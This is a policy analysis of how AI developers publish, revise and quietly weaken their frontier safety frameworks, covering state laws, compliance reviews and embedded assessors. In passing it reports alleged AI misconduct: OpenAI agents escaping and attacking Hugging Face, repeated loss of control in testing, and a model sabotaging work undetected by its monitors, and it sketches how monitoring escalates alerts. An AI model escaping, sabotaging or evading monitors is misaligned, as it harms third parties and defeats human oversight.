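The author, Zhu, was the only person who coded the changes, and used language models to assist with the coding and check it. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them. Three fresh runs of the same model then produced at least one disagreement on 249 commitments, often because the runs were more likely to code a change as partly announced. Zhu re-examined all 249, had the model code them again without access to the earlier answers, and revised many of the codes.

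This review lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The published interval for the lenient rate, 26% to 35%, does not account for disagreement about the coding, which moved the rate by 23 points in this review. The 30% is therefore much less certain than the interval suggests, and the 64% is more reliable.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They almost always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material, but less often about whether the company had announced it. On a standard scale of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 for announcement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The two models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared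 with Zhu's 58%, so a different coder would probably shift the results but not overturn them.

All of these models come from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The results show no obvious favouritism, since one of Anthropic's two revisions falls above the overall strict rate and the other below it, but human coders with no stake in the answer would be better. Zhu has released the materials so that others can repeat the work.

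The study does not compare AI developers with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Banks or drug companies might be no more forthcoming about changes to their safety policies. The study also gives every material change the same weight, including Microsoft's less frequent reviews and Anthropic's softened promise to pause, so the total does not measure how much protection the public lost.

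### Promises that are hard to check in any version

Announcing a change does little for outsiders if they can check neither the old promise nor the new one. Stelling and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the highest scores were 33% for OpenAI and 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

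The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop these practices, and the study describes its criteria as aspirational. It also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The method measures what companies wrote, so a careful company could score below a careless one that wrote a more thorough document.

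Scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals for judging whether promises constrain anyone. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Companies typically wrote that risk must not be "severe", or must be "acceptable", without saying what would count as either. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis. Outsiders can therefore often learn who will make the decision, but not what result would require them to stop.

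Revisions can make commitments harder to check. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated" through further testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", which would allow the company to comply without ever updating a safety case. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know which body is responsible.

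Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account. They accept that flexible wording may be sensible while the science is at an early stage.

### The retreats that were easier to see

The best-known retreats are from promises to pause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. The institute had asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, and one of the experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

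Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the reviewers who made this judgement share the Future of Life Institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. In the detailed discussion, the institute attributes the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI paused work on Astra.

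The silent revision study covers the same four companies, so it offers a partial check. It supports the claim about Anthropic, which explained its change at length. OpenAI listed its escape clause about rivals' models in its changelog. Meta disclosed in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new wording still bars release unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

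The claim about Google DeepMind is harder to assess. The company's first framework already let it choose further precautions over a pause, so it had a weaker promise to abandon. But version 3.0 allowed Google for the first time to consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu classed all 17 weakenings in that revision as silent or only partly announced.

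Three of the four companies told readers about their most serious retreats. A company can expect critics to notice when it drops a promise to pause, and may prefer to give its own reasons first. It risks less criticism by not mentioning that it has reduced a testing requirement or made a definition less specific.

### Who watches for changes

The main routine monitor is the AI Policy Watchtower, a dashboard where the Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher says it also tracks violations. Zhu credits the Watchtower with documenting the problem, but notes that it does not calculate a rate or test whether companies are less likely to announce changes that weaken their policies.

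Software can easily detect that a text has changed. Since November 2025, Open Terms Archive has used software to check the terms of 12 generative AI services twice a day. Those terms mostly cover how customers may use the products and how companies treat customer data, so the archive is no substitute for the Watchtower. Software of this kind also cannot determine whether an edit matters. Someone still has to find the old promise, compare it with the new one and read the company's explanation, and Zhu needed a language model's help to do this for 12 revisions.

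The changes that critics famously caught are therefore only a few of many, and they are not representative, because critics look hardest when a company is about to release a model. Garrison Lovely discovered that Anthropic had dropped its promise about ASL-4 in a revision that made 79 material changes, 44 of which the company had not fully announced. Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, Zhu counted 130 weakenings that companies had not fully announced, including 61 they had not mentioned at all. Many are probably minor, but the public disputes have covered only a handful. A developer that quietly loosens a promise has a fair chance that nobody will object, so publishing its framework puts less pressure on it.

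The count was possible only because the companies had published their frameworks. Some of the record was still hard to recover, and more than a dozen files came from the Internet Archive. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document, so readers can't check the company's description of its changes against those versions.

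## Laws and outside assessors that rest on the published frameworks

Publishing a framework might also constrain a developer indirectly, by giving lawmakers and inspectors a text to hold it to. California's legislature relied on this idea in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It therefore required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* opens with nearly the same finding. Both laws build on the voluntary frameworks, but companies still write the rules they must follow.

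### What the laws require

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors and the dangers of using their own models internally. The law lets each company choose its thresholds and safeguards, but it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

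With each new model, the company must publish summaries of the risk assessments done under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation without that excuse. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer's sincere belief in its own reading of the rule would therefore protect its statements about the rule, but might not excuse a failure to follow it.

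New York's law largely copies California's. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhu summarises what the Code requires of signatories that revise their frameworks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its fines for them in August 2026 |
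| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months |
| After a revision | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Write a changelog of how and why the framework changed; send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under Article 101 of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

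Lawmakers in both states reduced the penalties before finalizing the laws. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which investors then valued at $730 billion. The European maximum is much larger and would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover.

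New York may eventually go further than California, because its law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so both states' laws may not last.

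### How companies rewrote their frameworks for the law

A legal minimum can lead a developer to weaken a stronger promise. In February 2026 Microsoft went from promising to review its framework twice a year to promising one review a year, the legal minimum. Zhu quotes Microsoft's explanation that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", though the law allowed more frequent reviews.

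xAI's rule about lying went in a similar direction. In June 2026 the company replaced its numerical limit with a general promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk it identifies. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term. The new wording may suit a regulator, but an outsider can no longer compare a test score with it.

SB 53's duty to justify revisions has not obviously made companies more open about them. On Zhu's strict reading, companies failed to fully announce 60% of material changes in three revisions published before the law took effect, and 67% in five published afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse.

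### Two frameworks in one company

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its RSP to comply with the law. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. At the time, the RSP still contained the promise to pause. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic kept its detailed commitments where the law could not enforce them and gave the state a vague document.

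The criticism has merit, but keeping the promise to pause out of Anthropic's legal framework probably mattered less than it seems. Had the promise been in that framework, SB 53 would still have let Anthropic remove it in February 2026, as long as the company published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic would have faced a penalty only for breaking the promise while it was in force. Gallagher also points out that current laws don't stop a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient.

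The legal document is also fuller in some respects. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February, it moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework, where California can enforce them. In that framework, Anthropic also promises to publish a changelog with each material update, which SB 53 does not require. But Anthropic still seems to change the voluntary policy first. In July, it revised the compliance framework to match the RSP's threshold for automated AI research, which it had revised 16 days earlier.

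SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic told the public that it was following the RSP when it wasn't, California could arguably sue over the statement, even though the RSP is not the company's framework under SB 53.

OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. The new framework goes further than its Preparedness Framework in some respects and less far in others.

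| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Consequence for development | OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards for Critical models | OpenAI may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
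| Consequence for release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable risk unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |

The legal document covers more dangers. It brings back manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, though OpenAI sets no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that judgement out of date. The most important omission is the rule to halt development, which critics cited in August and which remains in the voluntary document. A model with Astra's hacking abilities would fall into Tier 3, but that tier triggers no automatic halt.

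OpenAI (2026) explains that it keeps both documents because the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer document applies the relevant parts to particular laws. The two also define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer document's definition depends on how much computing power was used to develop a model.

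There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, which would also serve Anthropic. A company that risks a fine for missing any published goal will promise less, and a separate voluntary document lets it aim higher. But the stronger promises are then the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

### Whether any regulator has acted

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Ten months later, there appears to have been no public enforcement action. Only California's Attorney General can seek the law's penalties for such a breach, so neither the Midas Project nor an OpenAI customer can sue over the alleged violation. New York's law does not let private parties sue either.

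In September the Midas Project complained again, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers in the system cards for three releases since May: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

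OpenAI has some defence in the text. It wrote that it would estimate risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it called most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. Its published results on hacking and biological weapons might also satisfy the law, even though they appear under other names. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of assessments made under the framework. So either OpenAI reviewed Astra for loss of control and had a result to summarise, or it didn't and seems to have departed from its framework.

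The missing rating would have been useful to readers. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's tests had found that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without its monitors detecting it.

California sued OpenAI in mid-November over the break-in at Hugging Face, as the California Department of Justice announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

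The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that the company had earlier ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

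The state cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on the document's first page, not SB 53. SB 53 is an awkward fit because a break-in that injures nobody counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only in narrow circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Nuisance law also lets a court order a company to remove a danger, which may be more useful to the state than a $1 million fine.

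The state does argue that OpenAI misled people with public assurances that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. Publishing safety claims can thus expose a developer to liability under older laws against deception. But the state sued after a cyberattack, while two detailed complaints about the frameworks had led to no visible action. The suit also drew on information from an investigation, which a watchdog could not have obtained by reading the frameworks.

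OpenAI has asked for rules that do not depend on each company's own framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August the company called on California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead, but might also be necessary. OpenAI was already adopting such monitoring, so the law would burden its competitors more.

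### Why a justification is not a list of changes

Suppose a developer halves how often it tests its models, ends its promise of early access for outside testers and raises one threshold. It publishes the new framework and explains in a note that it has simplified its testing commitments in light of experience. That note is a justification and might satisfy SB 53, but a reader would have to compare the two versions to discover any of the three changes.

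Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The developer in this example would have to state, among other things, that it had weakened its commitment by moving from testing every three months to every six. The EU Code comes closer to this than SB 53 because it requires a changelog for the framework, but a company could meet even that requirement with a line as vague as Microsoft's about its review schedule.

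Another gap in SB 53 is that it requires a justification only for a "material modification" of the framework, a term it does not define. A company might decide that loosening a single rule does not materially change a long document, and so give no explanation. Zhu's proposal applies to individual commitments, but someone would still have to decide which changes are material. A redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but Zhu warns that companies might then mark hundreds of trivial edits without pointing out the few that matter.

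A complete list could also arrive too late. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. If SB 53 had been in force, the company could have waited until 13 June, 22 days after the launch, to publish its justification. Zhu's duty would make such a change easier to find, but critics would need the list before the release to influence the decision.

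### The case for compliance reviews

People who have read a company's framework usually can't tell whether the company follows it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) recommend having an independent organisation check. They note that the company's own board and senior managers may not know either, because they depend on what the staff applying the framework tell them.

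Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance directly. Research on other kinds of audit has found that employees perform better when they expect to be audited, and sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. A review could also reassure competitors. This would be especially useful for the clauses in which OpenAI and Anthropic tie their safeguards to those of their rivals because, according to Holden Karnofsky, companies rarely know how good their rivals' safeguards are.

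In a thorough review, the reviewer turns the framework into a list of specific controls, then looks for evidence that each one is in place. Writing that list could have exposed the ambiguity in OpenAI's cybersecurity rule. To write a control for "safeguards against misalignment", a reviewer would have had to ask whether the rule also depended on a model's autonomy, possibly months before the answer affected an OpenAI product.

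Much depends on how ambitious the review is, and a company could truthfully advertise even the least ambitious kind as an "independent review". In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads the company's governance documents, the company discloses only that a review took place, and it does not hold any release for the result. In the fullest version, accountants and technical experts examine internal records and systems every year, publish a summary, and can find failures serious enough to delay some releases until the company fixes them.

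Reviews take up staff time, and a favourable report may create false confidence. Reviewers may also leak sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions that banks and other sensitive industries already use, such as logging which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see.

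Gallagher objects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because Anthropic had designed the framework to be easy to meet. Homewood and colleagues leave the quality of a framework to a separate review. Both the compliance check and the quality review are necessary, because a careful compliance check alone could make a weak framework look respectable.

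By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Earlier Californian proposals would have required outside audits, according to the law firm Steptoe, but SB 53 requires a company only to describe its approach to using third parties.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own staff, which no law required. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

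The comparison with banking overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand documents and order changes. METR has no such authority, and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. Still, an assessor who works alongside the staff can learn things that are not in any system card, and the company cannot suppress an unwelcome report.

A published framework also gives an assessor a standard to measure a developer against. In its November review of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, METR could name the threshold that the company's models might have crossed, because Anthropic had published that threshold. Anthropic had also shown METR private evidence, which let it support that judgement.

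In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). METR and Apollo Research mainly test what models can do and whether they deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying how models work. Each has a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, which could matter a great deal if a finding concerned a model close to launch.

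In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that none of twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. These agreements fall slightly short of that standard but come much closer to it than the frameworks did. No law requires either company to continue them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks before OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, a dispute began over how its staff could talk to one of them. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

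OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

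Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can share too much with an assessor while doing legitimate safety work. Outsiders cannot judge how serious any breach was without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. But the dismissals may make other staff less open with assessors, whichever account is right. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as one of the main obstacles to outside reviews, and an assessor who relies on interviews will learn less from people who fear for their jobs.

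SB 53 offers limited help here. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company. It does not mention outside assessors such as METR, so employees who talk to them depend largely on their employer's permission.

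## What the cases share, and how they weigh against the advantages of secrecy

A developer that kept its safety plans private would have avoided most of these disputes, because critics would have had no text to quote. The table sorts ten episodes by what the company had promised, whether outsiders noticed a departure, how the company responded, and how the promise disadvantaged it.

| Episode | Published promise | Noticed by outsiders | Answer or revision | Cost borne because of the promise |
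|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's overdue framework | A new version by 10 May 2025 | Within days | Published on 20 August | None visible |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No release if the model lies half the time or more | After release | Result excused in the model card; limit later dropped | None visible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A safety report for each major release | Within about a week | Model card after 22 days; outside testers mentioned later | Little |
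| Upgraded Deep Think | Reassessment after a material gain in performance | Within about a week | Corrected answer, then test results | None visible |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 tests | Defined before training an ASL-3 model | Seven months after removal | Explanation; promise not restored | None visible |
| Anthropic's insider standard | Protection against most insiders | One day after the launch it applied to | Reasons in the changelog; standard not restored | None visible |
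| Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards if doubt remains | No departure from this rule | None needed | Filters, security work, blocked requests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misalignment at High | Within five days | Clarification promised | None from the disputed rule |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic announced the removal | Later revisions; promise not restored | No pause |
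| OpenAI's Astra | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | OpenAI announced the rating | New controls; rewrite promised | Paused work, monitoring, limited access, partly because of the July break-in |

In eight of the ten cases, outsiders objected to a breach or a weakened promise. No company responded by restoring what it had removed, or by withdrawing or delaying a product. The closest any company came to changing its conduct was at xAI, whose model began refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent after a critic tested it.

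Companies mostly responded to critics with explanations, often within days. Clarifications were less common. Anthropic rewrote two passages that readers had found unclear, while OpenAI only promised to do the same. Companies also released documents that critics had asked for, such as xAI's framework and Google's model cards, but they had already said they would publish these, so criticism can at most have sped up their release.

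The two episodes that placed substantial burdens on developers, Claude Opus 4 and Astra, began inside the companies, when staff applied a published rule to test results that no outsider had seen. In an earlier example, from June 2025, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. If publication helped in these cases, it was probably because staff expected to have to explain themselves, not because a critic caught them.

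*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that this body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI, since it publishes its decisions, consults advisory committees and can withdraw a device's authorisation. Critics of AI developers had a good deal of information, but they got a justification only when the company chose to give one, and they could not impose consequences. California's Attorney General can impose them, but has not visibly done so over a framework.

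### What secrecy offers

The most familiar argument for secrecy is that published safety plans help attackers. *The Operational Security Failure in Anthropic's RSP v3*, an essay on the policy's February 2026 rewrite, argues that developers should share their safety roadmaps only with vetted organisations, under enforceable confidentiality agreements. The essay anticipates the usual reply, that good security should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. That may be true of cryptography, where mathematics protects the secret, but catching misuse is more like catching fraud. If a bank announced that it checked every transfer above $5,000, fraudsters would keep their transfers below that amount.

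*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the opposite view. It cites experience in computer security as strong evidence that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, and that people who report flaws responsibly make systems safer. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also finds parallels between the two fields in how outsiders contribute to security and how the public comes to trust a system.

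*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to decide between these positions. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the information anyway. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security but cannot assume it holds for AI research.

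By that test, most of what the frameworks contain is harmless to publish. A thief gains nothing from knowing xAI's limit on lying or how many researchers a model must replace before Anthropic counts it as highly capable. But Anthropic's footnote on insiders could help a thief, because it showed which employees the company was not promising to stop.

OpenAI's August account of its monitoring falls in between. OpenAI explained that detectors pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators, which look for problems such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, but it did not publish the patterns that trigger an alert. It also admitted that it had previously concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, leaving out some training and other activity in which models used tools. It disclosed this gap after expanding the coverage, much as security researchers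 usually wait for a fix before they publish a flaw.

A second advantage of secrecy is that managers can plan candidly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework, keeps a private document on when he thinks a company should pause even if its competitors don't. He believes such circumstances could arise, but has little confidence that he could define them well enough to base a commitment on them. Because the document is private, he can work on the question without competitors, investors or critics treating a draft as a promise.

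Writing for the public can improve planning too. Karnofsky helped write Anthropic's public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and found that gathering the information in one place made the company's weakest points easier to see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. That point answers the complaint about extra work, but not the worry that staff will write less frankly for outside readers.

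Legal liability seems to make companies more guarded than publicity does. Anthropic and OpenAI left some of their strongest promises out of the documents they wrote for California, even though they had already published those promises elsewhere.

Karnofsky also argues that companies should be free to revise their frameworks. He was frustrated that outsiders treated Anthropic's policy as a "sacred cow" and any loosening of it as dishonourable. He would rather they judged each change on its merits, because a company that is afraid to admit mistakes will leave bad rules in place. His complaint is fair, but Zhu's count shows that publication has not stopped companies from revising their frameworks.

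The last advantage of secrecy is that a company with no public threshold would not have to announce that it had crossed one, which might ease the pressure Karnofsky felt to find models below the threshold. But that pressure came mostly from the prospect of a pause, and a secret rule with the same consequence would create much the same pressure. Managers could also avoid a secret rule more easily, by ignoring it without anyone outside knowing instead of distorting the tests. Anthropic eased the pressure in 2026 by removing the consequence while continuing to publish its thresholds.

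### Do critics punish precise promises?

xAI could only be caught breaking its rule on lying because it had put a number in it. After the May 2025 dispute over ASL-4, someone proposed a public "wall of shame" for companies that back away from safety promises. A person who tracked such promises replied that this would discourage companies from making any that outsiders could test. A company that makes real commitments and breaks some, the reply continued, tends to be better than one that never makes any.

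The later record is consistent with this worry. Zhu found that when companies revised their thresholds and triggers, they repeatedly removed numbers. xAI later dropped its limit on lying. Neither fact shows that criticism caused the changes, and European law explains xAI's new wording at least as well.

One remedy is to give companies less credit for making no promise than for breaking one. In the same discussion, a reader suggested a table showing whether each company had promised nothing, made a promise, or followed through on each safety practice. Some graders already do something similar. The Midas Project and Stelling and colleagues both gave their best marks to Anthropic, one of the companies critics have criticized most.

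The person who raised the objection welcomed the table as progress but doubted that it would help much. They argued that nearly all the commitments were too weak or vague to compare and that promises about the future are easy to make, so outsiders should concentrate on what companies do. That is sensible where conduct is visible, but outsiders often learn from a public rule which conduct to look for.

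A legal minimum would deal with the problem more directly, because a company could no longer escape scrutiny by promising nothing. Gallagher points to American accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued against detailed rules in law because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right about policymakers, but doesn't think this is a reason to let companies write the standards themselves.

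### Promises that a company can change

Voluntary policies may offer little assurance in any case. In the debate over Anthropic's insider standard, the reader who defended last-minute changes conceded that such policies provide less assurance than people commonly suppose, because a company will ultimately do what it thinks best.

Karnofsky disputes the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, because the 2026 rewrite took a year of effort. A promise that takes a year to withdraw has some value, especially if a dangerous model might arrive within that year.

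Other changes, such as Anthropic's last-minute edit to its insider standard, seem to have been much easier to make. The assurance therefore depends on how hard a particular promise is for a company to change, which outsiders can rarely judge in advance. It also depends on someone keeping the old text. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current version accepts every unannounced weakening as the new baseline.

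### Companies without a framework

If publication constrains developers, those with detailed published frameworks should behave more cautiously than those without. At first sight, they do. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks scored highest, took the two most burdensome steps in the table. No comparable step is on record for the six Seoul signatories without a framework, or for Cohere, whose framework scored lowest.

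This is weak evidence for three reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models, so they reach dangerous thresholds first, whereas a smaller developer may never have had a model worth pausing. Anthropic was worried about catastrophe before it published anything, and would probably have been more careful than most companies anyway. And companies that publish more reveal more of their sacrifices. If Mistral had privately delayed a model for safety reasons, outsiders might never have heard about the delay.

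Ryan Greenblatt judged that OpenAI and Google protected comparably risky models much less than Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4. All three companies had published frameworks, so publication alone cannot explain the difference. Anthropic's stricter rule might explain it, and so might greater concern among Anthropic's managers.

Nobody can observe the same company following the same rule in secret. The closest example is the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies will know the details, and the leaked parts don't seem to address many of the main safety concerns. Outsiders can criticise the leaked parts, but they can't check whether a particular release complied with the rest.

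### Publishing the promise but not the defences

A developer could publish its commitments and withhold its security details. The Seoul commitments already allow this, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra. The threshold was public, but OpenAI described its new controls only in general terms, such as "enhanced model weight protections". It said it would provide recommended controls to the outside organisations that would run the riskier tests.

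Seven of the eight disputes in the table could still have happened under this arrangement. They depended on a date, a test score, a missing report, an earlier version of a policy or a sentence about when safeguards apply, none of which would help anyone steal or misuse a model. The exception is the dispute over Anthropic's insider standard. A company could reasonably call its list of excluded employees a security detail, and if Anthropic had redacted it, Greenblatt would not have known that the list had grown.

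A developer could also use the arrangement to hide more than defences. Lawfare, a legal publication, examined four draft bills that would require companies to publish safety plans. Each would let a developer remove whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, with no process for verifying or contesting the decision. If companies could withhold test results in the same way, critics could not have made their cases about Grok Code Fast 1 and Deep Think either.

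Someone outside the company therefore needs to see the full text. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that companies could give commercially sensitive information to the government at little risk, if the government can keep it secure. An embedded assessor could also read the full text. In the insider case, an assessor could have reported that Anthropic had narrowed its standard just before a launch, without naming the systems or employees involved.

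### A worked comparison

When a company weakens a promise, the accountability benefit of having published it is roughly:

**Chance that someone notices × chance that notice changes the company's conduct × harm avoided**

All the numbers in this table are invented. Harm and cost are in the same arbitrary points.

| | Publish everything | Withhold security details |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone notices | 40% | 35% |
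| Chance that notice changes conduct | 5% | 5% |
| Harm avoided if it does | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit | 20 | 17.5 |
| Cost of disclosure | 15 | 5 |
| Benefit minus cost | 5 | 12.5 |

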